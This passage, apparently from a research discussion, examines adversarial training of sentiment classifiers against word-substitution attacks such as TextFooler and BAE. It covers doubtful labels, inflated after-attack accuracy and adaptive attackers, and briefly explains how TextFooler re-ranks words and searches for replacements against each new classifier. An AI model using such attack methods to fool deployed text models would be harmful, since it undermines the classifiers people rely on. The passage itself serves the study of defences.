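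There could be many such errors. In Jin and colleagues' test, people labeled the original and altered sentences differently 8% of the time, though some of that disagreement is ordinary inconsistency between readers. At that rate, about 590 of the 7,382 TextFooler examples that Morris and colleagues added would have doubtful labels, or 3.5% of the enlarged training set. The share would be several times higher for an attack like BAE, which preserved sentiment much less often in short reviews.

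Wrong labels can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. After-attack accuracy is the share of the classifier's answers that match the original labels, so a classifier that has learned to ignore real reversals of sentiment gets a higher score. This could explain part of the rise from 11.5% to 18.7%. Ruling it out would require people to label the altered test sentences.

It is less clear whether training examples also need good English. Chen, Gao and colleagues recommend high-quality texts with small changes, while the 2019 survey accepts visible errors if the aim is to harden a model.

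The training method of Hauser and colleagues is evidence that unnatural texts can be useful for training. It replaces so many words that it must have produced many unnatural sentences, yet it cut TextFooler's success rate on Yelp by about two-thirds. The labels probably stayed correct because Yelp reviews are long enough to keep their sentiment after many bad replacements. The method could more easily make the label wrong for a 20-word sentence from MR.

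The method also generated new altered texts for every batch, whereas Jin, Morris and their colleagues added a fixed set. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender who knows the attacker's method can train against its output, but an attacker who acts after the defender can adapt. TextFooler does this by ranking the words and searching for replacements again for each new classifier. Training on examples that fooled the old classifier may therefore prepare the new one poorly for an attack, even if every label is correct.
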